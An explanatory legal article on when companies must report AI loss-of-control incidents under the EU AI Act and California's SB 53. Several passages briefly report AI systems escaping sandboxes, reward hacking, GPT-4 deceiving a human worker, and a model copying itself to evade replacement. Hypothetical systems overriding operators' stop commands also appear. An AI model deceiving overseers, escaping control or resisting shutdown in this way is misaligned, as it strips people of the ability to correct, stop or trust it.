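# Reporting AI loss-of-control events under the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

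## What does it mean to lose control of an AI system, and who has to report it?

AI incident reporting means telling a public authority when an AI system has caused harm or behaved dangerously. As of October 2026, three legal duties can require a company to report. Two come from the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies in every member state. Article 73 covers AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and Article 55 covers the most advanced general-purpose models, the kind companies use to build chatbots and coding agents. The third duty comes from SB 53, a 2025 California law on the developers of very large models.

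All three can cover an event in which people lose control of an AI system, but none uses loss of control alone as its general test for reporting. Whether a company must report therefore depends on what else happened, the company's role and where the system was running.

### Loss of control

People lose control of an AI system when those responsible for it can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. An error alone is not a loss of control. If a bank's credit-scoring system wrongly rejects applicants, the system has malfunctioned and the bank may have a legal problem, but it can still switch the system off once it notices.

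Suppose instead that an electricity company runs an AI system that balances the load on its grid. An engineer orders the system to stop disconnecting a district, but it continues, or stops and then resumes an hour later. This is loss of control over a deployed system. The system is in commercial use, the company running it probably did not build it, and the company's customers are the ones harmed.

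Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access, and the model exploits a software flaw to get out. The developer itself has lost control of the model, and outsiders may not notice. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe a real case from July 2026 in which agents that OpenAI was testing left their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models.

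Where the loss of control happens matters legally because Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems on the EU market. These can include the grid system, but not a model that has never left the laboratory.

People can lose control of an AI system even if it has no will of its own. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis for California legislators, traces the problem to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a system for reaching a goal. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, used this method to train a system to play a boat-racing game. The system learned to circle in a harbour, hitting other boats and catching fire, because this scored more points than winning the race. The analysis also describes tests in which models got around human oversight. In one, GPT-4 told a human worker that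 it was a vision-impaired person so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website. In another, a model due for replacement copied its own code onto the computer intended for its successor.

In September 2025, the committee acknowledged that these were all research settings and added that experts disagreed considerably about how large the risk was. The Hugging Face breach also began in a test, but it harmed a company that had no part in the test.

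Escape and deception can also occur separately. A model can leave a sandbox while the developer's logs record every step, or it can falsify those logs while staying inside the sandbox. California's law depends on this distinction.

### Why governments want reports

The company that trains a model has the logs, the test results and the staff who can interpret them, while a regulator has only what the company publishes. Arnold and Llerena cite this gap as the basic reason for mandatory reporting, since companies may be reluctant to disclose serious events that reflect badly on them.

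The other reason is prevention. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) makes this case on behalf of an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened, and SB 53 was an attempt to put the group's recommendations into law. The report draws on older reporting systems. American authorities collect reports of aircraft incidents, medical problems after vaccination and cyberattacks, and NASA runs a confidential channel for aviation safety reports on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. Such systems record near misses as well as accidents. By comparing many reports, a regulator can spot a weakness that several products share and warn other companies before it causes a second accident. The regulator also doesn't need to predict every kind of failure in advance, which is useful because AI systems keep failing in ways their developers didn't expect.

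The European Commission gives similar reasons in *AI Act* (2025), a consultation notice on Article 73: early detection of risks, accountability, quick action and public trust.

Bommasani and colleagues point out that any reporting system has to settle which events count, what a report contains, who must file it and who receives it. The last two questions are easier to answer.

### Who reports, and to whom

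The AI Act distinguishes an AI system's provider from its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority in the course of its work. If a software firm sells a tool that ranks job applicants and a supermarket chain uses it to hire cashiers, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

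The opening paragraph of Article 73 puts the duty to report on providers, though people often think it falls on whoever was using the system when it failed. The article is easy to misread this way because, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page, the 15-day limit runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, and a later paragraph allows either of them to send an incomplete first report.

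Article 26(5) requires deployers to notify others of serious incidents. A supermarket chain that identifies one must immediately inform first the firm that provides the software, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Article 73 applies to the chain in the firm's place only if the chain cannot reach the firm. AI CERTs, a certification company, says deployers act when providers "stay silent", which is a looser condition than the Act's.

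Article 55 applies to a different actor, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk. This company makes the underlying model, which other firms may build into hundreds of products. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

California uses the term "frontier developer" for anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold is ten times the European one, so a model between the two can fall under Article 55 but not SB 53. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Large developers have extra duties, but every frontier developer must report incidents. This duty also covers models that the developer uses only in-house, since the state's reporting form must, according to the committee, ask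 whether the incident involved internal use.

One company can hold several of these roles at once. A firm that trains a very large model, builds a hiring tool on it and sells that tool in Europe is a model provider, a system provider and a frontier developer.

Three kinds of authority receive the reports:

- Market surveillance authorities are national bodies that police product rules in each member state. They receive most Article 73 reports and must pass word of every serious incident to the European Commission immediately.
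- The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Since July 2026 it has also been the designated recipient of certain Article 73 reports.
- The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, known as Cal OES, receives reports under SB 53.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, widened the AI Office's role. Under the amended Article 75, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider reports to the AI Office if it, or a company in the same group, also developed the general-purpose model inside its high-risk system. Providers of systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines also report there. The first rule has exceptions, including critical infrastructure, regulated products and certain systems that police forces, border agencies and banks provide. An incident with the grid system described above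 would therefore normally go to a national authority, even if one company had built both the system and its model.

As of October 2026 the three duties compare as follows.

| Regime | Who reports | About what | To whom | Main deadline | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Serious incident: one of the listed harms, with a causal link to the system | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred, or the AI Office in the cases above | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 2 August 2026 on paper; in practice 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
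| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident involving the model | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary Code of Practice | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident: three kinds defined by harm, one by deception | Cal OES; for an imminent danger, a law enforcement or public safety agency | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |

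Article 73 has two sets of dates because the Omnibus postponed only part of the Act. The general starting date of 2 August 2026 still covers Article 73, but the official text on EUR-Lex defers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules that make a system "high-risk". The duty therefore most likely exists today but has no systems to apply to. The law firms Orrick, in *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and Reed Smith, in *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, both treat 2 December 2027 as the effective date for the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and critical infrastructure. Article 26(5), the source of the deployer's duty, is also postponed.

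The chapter containing Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113* page, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. Companies whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The Code of Practice in the table is a voluntary document from July 2025 that model providers can use to show they comply with the Act. Its deadlines depend on the kind of incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists tiers of two, five, ten and fifteen days. The five-day tier covers serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). This tier is in the Code but has no counterpart in Article 73.

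### Harm and behaviour as triggers

A harm-based trigger requires a report only after a specified injury or loss has occurred, while a behaviour-based trigger requires one because of what the model did, whether or not anyone was harmed.

Suppose the grid system in the earlier example ignores the engineer. The event meets the EU definition of a serious incident if it causes a serious and irreversible disruption of the power supply, but not if a colleague cuts the system off by hand before any house loses electricity. The engineer lost control to the same degree in both cases. Under a harm-based rule, the company does not have to report the second event, even though aviation regulators have learned a lot from near misses of this kind.

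The definition of a serious incident also covers cases where no one has lost control of the system. A hiring tool that discriminates against women can cause a serious incident because the definition includes breaches of fundamental-rights law, even though the provider could correct or withdraw the tool at any time.

Both European duties use this harm-based definition. SB 53 uses both kinds of trigger. It counts loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights, and another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments to the bill narrowed some of these categories to incidents that result in harm.

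The remaining category is based on a model's behaviour, whether or not anyone is hurt. It applies when a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer must therefore judge how dangerous the behaviour was before it knows whether it has to report. Arnold and Llerena object that a report is supposed to produce that information, and that a law should not require it beforehand. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically, so the wording also matters outside California.

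A harm-based trigger is easier to apply because a company usually knows whether someone has died, whereas two competent engineers may disagree about whether a model deceived them or merely did something they had not expected. But with a harm-based trigger, the authority learns of the danger late.

### A risk to assess in advance

Recital 110 of the AI Act shows that European lawmakers had loss of control in mind. It lists unintended problems of control and of alignment with human intent among the concerns about powerful models, and it also mentions models that make copies of themselves. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles and create no duties of their own.

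According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code of Practice requires its signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive cyber capabilities; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, they must work out how it could materialise, test the model, and compare the result with limits they set beforehand. They should release the model only if the risk is acceptable.

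These duties cover the possibility of losing control. Once a provider has lost control of a model, Article 55 requires a report only if the event is a serious incident, and the Code cannot widen the Act's definition of that term. A provider could lose control in the way its own scenario described and still have no clear duty to file an incident report if nobody was injured and nothing was damaged.

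The AI Office might still learn of a near miss indirectly. Under the Code, a near miss in which a systemic risk has materialised can oblige a signatory to re-examine its safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages such risks. If the signatory then changes the framework, it must give the AI Office the unredacted new version and its reasons for the change within five business days, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary of the commitment. How much this tells the AI Office about the near miss depends largely on how the company explains the change.

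## When must a failure of a high-risk AI system be reported under Article 73 of the EU AI Act?

A provider must report under Article 73 when its high-risk system has had an incident or malfunction, one of the harms listed in Article 3(49) has followed, and it is at least reasonably likely that the system caused the harm. Loss of control can be the malfunction, but it is not itself a condition for reporting.

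The Act leaves most of these terms open. The fullest official interpretation is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published on 26 September 2025. Article 73(7) requires the Commission to issue such guidance. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* (2025), Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but as of October 2026 the Commission does not appear to have adopted one. The draft does not bind the courts, and several of its lists still end in placeholders where examples should go.

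### High-risk systems

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the uses, including hiring, credit scoring, policing, critical infrastructure and emergency patient triage. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, and an AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by those laws.

The Commission consulted until 23 June 2026 on separate draft guidelines for classifying systems as high-risk. According to Mondaq's *EU Commission Opens Public Discusson On Draft Guidelines* (2026), classification depends on the system's intended purpose. A general chatbot therefore does not become high-risk merely because a nurse asks it which patient to see first. The guidelines also cover a "filter" that exempts some systems with an Annex III use. Providers assess for themselves whether their systems qualify, and a provider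 that wrongly exempts a system will probably not report incidents involving it.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed the product route. Under its recitals, a safety component should be something meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

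A less prominent amendment matters more for loss of control. The official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moves machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The Act's reporting duty does not apply to products in Section B, such as cars, aircraft and ships, because they have their own safety rules. If the AI safety component of a factory robot fails to respond to the stop button and the robot crushes a worker, Article 73 most likely no longer requires a report. The Commission's draft predates the change and still lists machinery as an example of a product that Article 73 covers.

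The Act applies to anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, whether they are based inside or outside the Union (Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

### Incidents and malfunctions

The Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident". The European Commission treats a malfunction as any failure to perform as intended, or to reach the performance the provider stated in its technical documentation. Its examples are misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and "unexpected system behaviour".

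Nearly every loss of control over a deployed system would meet this condition. For example, a system that keeps running after an operator orders it to stop is not performing as intended, and the provider can call this a malfunction before it knows the cause.

The draft also cites definitions from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks AI incidents. The OECD calls an event that causes actual harm an "AI incident" and one that could cause harm an "AI hazard". Under these definitions, a system that escapes its operators' control without causing harm is a hazard, and Article 73 does not require reports of hazards.

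### The four harms

Article 3(49) lists the following harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's definition of serious harm to health draws on its guidance on medical devices. Such harm includes life-threatening illness, impairment of a bodily function (even if temporary), a hospital stay or a longer one than planned, and psychological illness that keeps someone from day-to-day activities. It also includes medical treatment needed to prevent a life-threatening or impairing outcome, so an incident can be reportable even if an unplanned operation prevented that outcome.

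The infrastructure test is much harder to meet because the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. A disruption is serious if, for example, it could create an imminent threat to life, destroys key infrastructure or disrupts social and economic activity. For "irreversible", the Commission looks at whether:

- someone must rebuild physical infrastructure or replace specialised equipment that is not readily available
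- water, soil or air is contaminated
- essential records, such as patient data or civil registries, are lost beyond reliable recovery
- a critical site such as a power substation or rail junction is out of action for years
- a satellite is lost and replacing it would take years

Suppose the AI system that balances an electricity grid keeps a district disconnected for six hours before engineers restore the supply in full. On this reading, the disruption is serious but not irreversible, so the provider would have to report it only if the blackout also caused one of the other harms, for instance by killing someone who depended on a ventilator at home. If the system instead overloads and destroys a substation that takes years to replace, the disruption itself meets the definition.

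The Act does not limit the rights category to serious infringements, but the Commission argues that only those that significantly interfere with rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights on a large scale should be reportable, since authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit score that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of particular ethnic backgrounds. The Act does not require infringements to be large-scale, and a court could find that one person's case is enough.

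The main test for property damage is whether it leaves the property unfit for its intended use. The amount of damage is "not decisive", according to the draft, but should exceed 5% of the purchase price. The provider should also consider whether the property can be restored, its cultural value, and how its loss would affect people's livelihoods. The draft does not explain whether data count as property, so it is unclear what a provider should do if its system deletes a customer's files without causing physical damage. For environmental damage, the Commission points to existing EU directives and considers how long the damage lasts, how far it extends and whether it can be reversed.

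### Causation

The system can lead to the harm "directly or indirectly". The European Commission uses a test familiar from liability law, which is whether the harm would have happened in the same form without the incident or malfunction. The causal link is sufficient if the harm probably would not have.

Most of the examples of indirect causation involve a person who acts on the system's output. In one, a system misreads a medical image, a physician relies on the reading, and the patient receives the wrong treatment. In another, a credit-scoring system flags someone as unreliable, and the bank refuses the loan. A provider therefore cannot avoid reporting simply because a human made the final decision.

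The Commission's draft guidance would, however, limit indirect causation to systems in their intended use or reasonably foreseeable misuse. It would exclude incidents that result from users' wrong or unexpected use or from their unexpected errors. After a loss of control, a provider might invoke this limit by arguing that the operators gave the wrong command or ignored the instructions for stopping the system. But Article 3(49) contains no exception for users' errors, so the draft is narrower than the law it interprets.

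### Deadlines and the first report

According to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), the provider must report immediately after establishing a causal link "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link", so it does not need to be certain of the cause. The general limit of 15 days is a maximum, and a provider that sees the link on day 4 should not wait until day 15.

A death shortens the limit to 10 days, and the provider must then report as soon as it suspects a link between the system and the death. The limit is two days for irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement", which Article 3(61) defines as a breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in several member states. If the same fault makes a hiring tool reject women in three countries at once, the provider probably has two days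 rather than 15. The European Commission adds that a widespread infringement must also be a serious incident for the two-day limit to apply.

Article 73(5) allows a provider to submit an incomplete initial report and complete it later, because two days is rarely long enough to understand a failure. For infrastructure in particular, the Commission says the provider should send an initial report even if nobody yet knows whether a disruption is irreversible. Authorities may therefore receive reports of some events that turn out not to meet the definition of a serious incident.

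It is less clear when the 15 or 10 days begin, since the Act mentions the deployer's awareness of the incident as well as the provider's. The Commission's summary mentions only the provider's. The most natural reading is that the deployer's awareness counts when the deployer has to report in the provider's place, but the text could also mean that the period starts as soon as either of them knows. The draft also does not explain what "aware" means, which matters because a company may know of a death days before it suspects the AI system.

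If the provider does not know exactly where the incident occurred, the Commission uses the deployer's place of business to decide which national authority receives the report. When a provider has to report to the AI Office instead, the AI Office must pass the information to the authority in the provider's home country, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amended Act. If such a provider is Irish and its system harms someone in Spain, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority, but the rule does not mention the Spanish one.

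### Investigating without destroying the evidence

After a serious incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Under Article 73(6), it must inform the authorities before altering the system during the investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

If a high-risk system ignores its operators, the provider can fix it, but it should tell the authority before making any change that might erase evidence of what happened. The European Commission counts software updates and configuration changes to the components involved as possible alterations, along with overwriting training data, switching off monitoring tools and modifying log files. A change matters most if it could prevent investigators from reconstructing the sequence of events.

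The provider must also cooperate with the authority, which in the Commission's view means answering within 24 hours. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority also informs the public bodies that protect those rights.

### The deployer's part

Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions for use and to report a serious incident immediately, which the European Commission interprets as within 24 hours.

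The Commission considers a provider unreachable when it has not answered within 24 hours. The deployer must then report in the provider's place, by the same deadlines, although it may not have the technical documentation or know how the model works.

Article 26(5) also imposes a duty that applies whether or not harm has occurred. A deployer must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and stop using the system, if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. Article 20 requires the provider to investigate and inform the authority once it knows of such a risk.

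These duties cover some of the near misses that Article 73 leaves out. The electricity company whose staff cut off the grid system by hand before anyone lost power may well have a risk to notify. But the company has to judge whether the risk is serious enough, with no fixed number of days in which to decide.

### Where other laws take over

For some systems, Article 73 requires reports only of fundamental rights breaches, because other EU laws already require reports of the other harms.

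If an AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73(10) requires its provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The rules on medical devices cover deaths and injuries. Some of the European Commission's examples of indirect causation, such as the misread medical image, would therefore often fall outside Article 73, even though they illustrate causation well.

Article 73(9) makes a similar exception for the uses in Annex III. It applies to "providers that are subject to" EU laws with equivalent reporting obligations, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy. The Commission applies the exception broadly to critical infrastructure, because operators in energy, water, transport and digital infrastructure already report under two directives, NIS2 on cybersecurity and CER on the resilience of critical entities. In the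 Commission's view, AI systems in these sectors need an Article 73 report only when they violate fundamental rights. Its example is a system that decides where to cut electricity and systematically picks low-income areas.

Under this reading, providers of AI systems made for critical infrastructure would hardly ever have to report an irreversible disruption of that infrastructure, even though the Act lists such a disruption as a serious incident and gives it the shortest deadline. Elsewhere in the same draft, the Commission says that a disruption reported under NIS2 should also count as a serious incident if it is irreversible and an AI system caused it.

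The wording of Article 73(9) supports a narrower exception, which depends on whether the provider is subject to the other law. NIS2 and CER mainly bind the company that runs the grid. A software firm that only supplies the system may not be subject to either, and would then still have to file a full report. The final guidance would have to settle this.

The NIS2 and CER directives can be stricter than Article 73 on loss of control. NIS2 covers incidents that are "capable of causing" severe disruption, and operators must send an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report a month later. CER also covers incidents that could significantly disrupt essential services. Under these directives, an electricity company might therefore have to report a near miss that Article 73 doesn't cover, although the report would go to a cybersecurity or infrastructure authority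 that may not be looking for problems with AI. Lawmakers were still negotiating changes to NIS2 as of July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

Banks and insurers have a comparable exception because they report major IT incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. But for lifts and toys, a provider may have to report the same incident twice, under the AI Act and under the product's own rules.

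### When the duty starts

The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to December 2027 and August 2028, but Article 73, which is in Chapter IX, still applies from 2 August 2026. The recitals attribute the postponement to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment procedures.

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of regulation, follows the literal wording and treats the duty to report as applicable from 2 August 2026 to providers of systems in Section A products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. That would mean the Omnibus brought the duty forward for these providers, because the original Act had postponed the product route "and the corresponding obligations" to August 2027, while the new wording postpones only the three sections.

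Two other provisions suggest the opposite. Article 6, which makes a system high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections, so there is no legal basis yet for calling a particular lift controller high-risk. Article 111(2), in the version that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, also exempts systems that were on the market before "the date of application of Chapter III", unless their design changes significantly from that date on. The phrase is slightly unclear because different sections of Chapter III start to apply at different times, but it most plausibly refers to the dates in 2027 and 2028, so every system on sale today would seem to be exempt.

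The better reading is therefore that no provider yet has to report under Article 73 as of October 2026. No court has confirmed this, and a cautious manufacturer of a Section A product might report anyway. Its customers do not yet have a matching duty to tell the manufacturer about incidents.

The exemption for older systems will also limit the number of reports after 2027. A hiring tool that went on sale in 2025 stays outside the Act unless its design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

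### Penalties

Article 73 is not among the provisions whose breach can be fined under Article 99(4). Those fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

A provider that fails to report normally faces whatever penalty national law sets. Article 99(1) requires each member state to lay down effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for any infringement of the Act, and the amounts can differ between countries. Article 99(4) sets a fine for breaching certain duties, including the provider's duty to have a quality management system, which must contain a procedure for reporting serious incidents. A provider with no such procedure can therefore face that fine, while one that has a procedure but fails to use it may not.

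Deployers, by contrast, can be fined because Article 26 is on the list. A hospital that does not tell the provider about a serious incident risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, though member states decide how far fines apply to public bodies.

The Omnibus closed the gap for providers under the AI Office's supervision by adding Article 75c, which allows the AI Office to impose the fines in Article 99(4) for infringements of any applicable provision, "including those not listed". The maximum penalty for the same failure to report can therefore depend on whether a company built its system on its own general-purpose model or on someone else's.

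### A death in an emergency department

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to rank the patients waiting in its emergency department. The system came onto the market after 2 December 2027, so the exemption for older systems does not apply. Its provider, an independent software firm, reports to a national authority. The system is not a medical device. If it were, the death in this example would fall under the rules on medical devices.

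On Tuesday 11 January 2028, a nurse moves a man with chest pain to the top of the list. The system moves him back down. She tries again and then switches to manual ranking, but the system keeps reordering the list. The man dies in the waiting room that evening. The staff realise the same day that the system probably caused his death, but the hospital does not tell the provider until Friday.

| Day | Date | What happens | Legal effect |
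|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 January | The system overrides the nurse and the patient dies | The hospital must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority |
| 1 | 12 January | The hospital has not contacted the provider | The 24 hours in the Commission's draft run out |
| 3 | 14 January | The hospital informs the provider | The provider must investigate, and report as soon as it suspects a causal link |
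| 10 | 21 January | | Last day to report if the hospital's awareness started the 10 days |
| 13 | 24 January | | Last day to report if the provider's awareness started them |

The provider should send a first report at once, even an incomplete one, rather than use all of this time, because the hospital's account already gives it reason to suspect a link. It should add the results of its investigation later. Reporting by 21 January at the latest also avoids the dispute about whose awareness counts. Before updating the ranking software, the provider should tell the authority and preserve the logs that show how the system reversed the nurse's decisions. The hospital has probably broken Article 26(5) by waiting three days.

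Suppose instead that the system had followed the staff's instructions throughout but had wrongly ranked the man as low risk, and the nurse had trusted the ranking. Nobody would have lost control of the system, but the provider would still have to report within 10 days because a malfunction would have contributed to a death.

If the system overrides the nurse but a doctor notices the man and treats him in time, the staff have lost control just as before. The provider may still have to report within 15 days if the delay means he needs an emergency operation or a longer hospital stay. If the delay does him no harm and he needs no extra treatment, there is no serious incident, but the hospital would still have to stop using the system and warn the provider and the authority about the risk.

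## When must the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk report an incident?

A company that makes a general-purpose model with systemic risk must report serious incidents involving the model. The harms that count are the same as under Article 73, but they don't have to come from a high-risk system. Suppose a general chatbot tells a user to stop taking heart medication and the user dies. Article 73 most likely doesn't apply, because a general chatbot has no high-risk purpose. The maker of the underlying model may still have to report the death under Article 55(1)(c).

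A single clause in Article 55, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, requires the provider to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The provider reports to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The clause sets no deadline in days and doesn't specify when a national authority should also receive a report. Unlike Article 73, it also doesn't specify where an incident must occur, so a provider can't tell from it whether to report a death in Canada involving a model it also sells in Europe.

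The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 doesn't cover this duty, so its interpretation of words such as "irreversible" doesn't formally apply to model providers. But this duty and the one in Article 73 depend on the same definition, and the Commission would struggle to justify interpreting it in two different ways.

### Which companies have the duty

The extra duties for a model with systemic risk can apply before the Commission classifies it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for model providers, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold of 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will. The company can argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it notifies the company of its decision. If it disagrees, they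 apply from when the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

A provider that releases its model as open source must still report incidents. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually doesn't have to, because the Commission considers it a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose a small firm strips the safeguards from a powerful open model using little compute, and the modified model contributes to a death. The firm normally has no duty to report under Article 55, though the original developer may have one if it finds out.

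The experts who led drafting of the Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter expected the duties to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and they urged the Commission to update that threshold.

### A definition written for systems

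Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads to one of the listed harms, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). But Article 55 binds providers of models, which the Act distinguishes from systems. Under Recital 97, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

Taken literally, the two provisions require a model provider to report incidents in AI systems that contain its model. This covers most of what can go wrong, since people almost always use a model through a chatbot, a coding agent or some other product. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The requirement therefore probably covers many laboratory tests too, since a model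 that engineers have connected to a command line and given a task fits that definition. The theft of a file of model weights from a server is not yet an incident in an AI system, because the file alone doesn't meet the definition.

A more flexible interpretation replaces "AI system" with "model" wherever Article 55 applies. The argument for it is that lawmakers wrote Article 55 for models and can't have meant to borrow a definition that leaves models out. However, Article 3 applies its definitions to the whole Act, and a court may hesitate to rewrite one when doing so could lead to a fine.

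A company could also argue for a much narrower duty, to report only when it provides both the model and the system. This is hard to defend because general-purpose models are used in other firms' products, and the AI Office would then hear nothing from the model providers about most incidents in those products.

The European Commission's *Recital 115*, which reproduces part of the Act's explanatory text, supports the flexible interpretation. Under the recital, the model's provider should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". This wording links the incident to the model, which Article 55(1)(c) doesn't do expressly. The word "development" also suggests that incidents during training or testing can count. But a recital can't override an exclusion elsewhere in the Act.

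Under any of these interpretations, the incident must still lead to one of the listed harms.

### How signatories look for incidents

Commitment 9 of the Safety and Security chapter sets out a procedure for meeting the one-clause duty. The company that trained a model often does not see the harm firsthand, so under Measure 9.1 signatories review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and consider the post-release monitoring methods listed in the chapter. They also tell users, downstream providers and firms that modify the model how to report incidents, either to the signatory or directly to the authorities.

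According to the chapter, the information that explains an incident is often scattered across companies and may be overwritten before the model's maker hears of the harm. Signatories therefore have to keep relevant records before an incident occurs.

### What a report contains

Measure 9.2 lists what the signatory must report to the best of its knowledge. The initial report covers:

- when the incident began and ended
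- the resulting harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events that led to it
- the model involved
- the available material that shows the model's involvement
- what the signatory has done or intends to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

Signatories can provide two further items later. The first is a root cause analysis, which describes the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them, and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. The second is any pattern from the signatory's monitoring that is connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. The chapter defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Under Commitment 9, signatories report near misses to the AI Office only as background to an incident that did cause harm.

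If the signatory doesn't know something yet, it records what is missing and reports anyway. The level of detail depends on how severe the incident is.

The European Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. act legal notes that the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. Companies submit documents about their duties through EU SEND, a confidential platform, according to the Commission's guidance for model providers.

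### Deadlines under the Code

Under Measure 9.3, the deadline for the initial report depends on what the model's involvement led to. Three of the four possible deadlines match the main ones in Article 73.

| Result | Initial report under the Code | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No equivalent |
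| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 for a widespread infringement |

The period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. If a developer reads about a power cut on Monday and learns on Friday that its model helped cause it, the two days run from Friday. A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved, even indirectly, is enough to start the period. This rule is clearer than the one in Article 73, but it gives more time to a company that is slow to investigate. The measure also allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances", which it doesn't define.

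After the initial report, the signatory sends an intermediate report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. An incident is resolved once the signatory has taken measures to remedy the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The signatory then has 60 days to send a final report. The Code doesn't limit how long an incident can stay unresolved.

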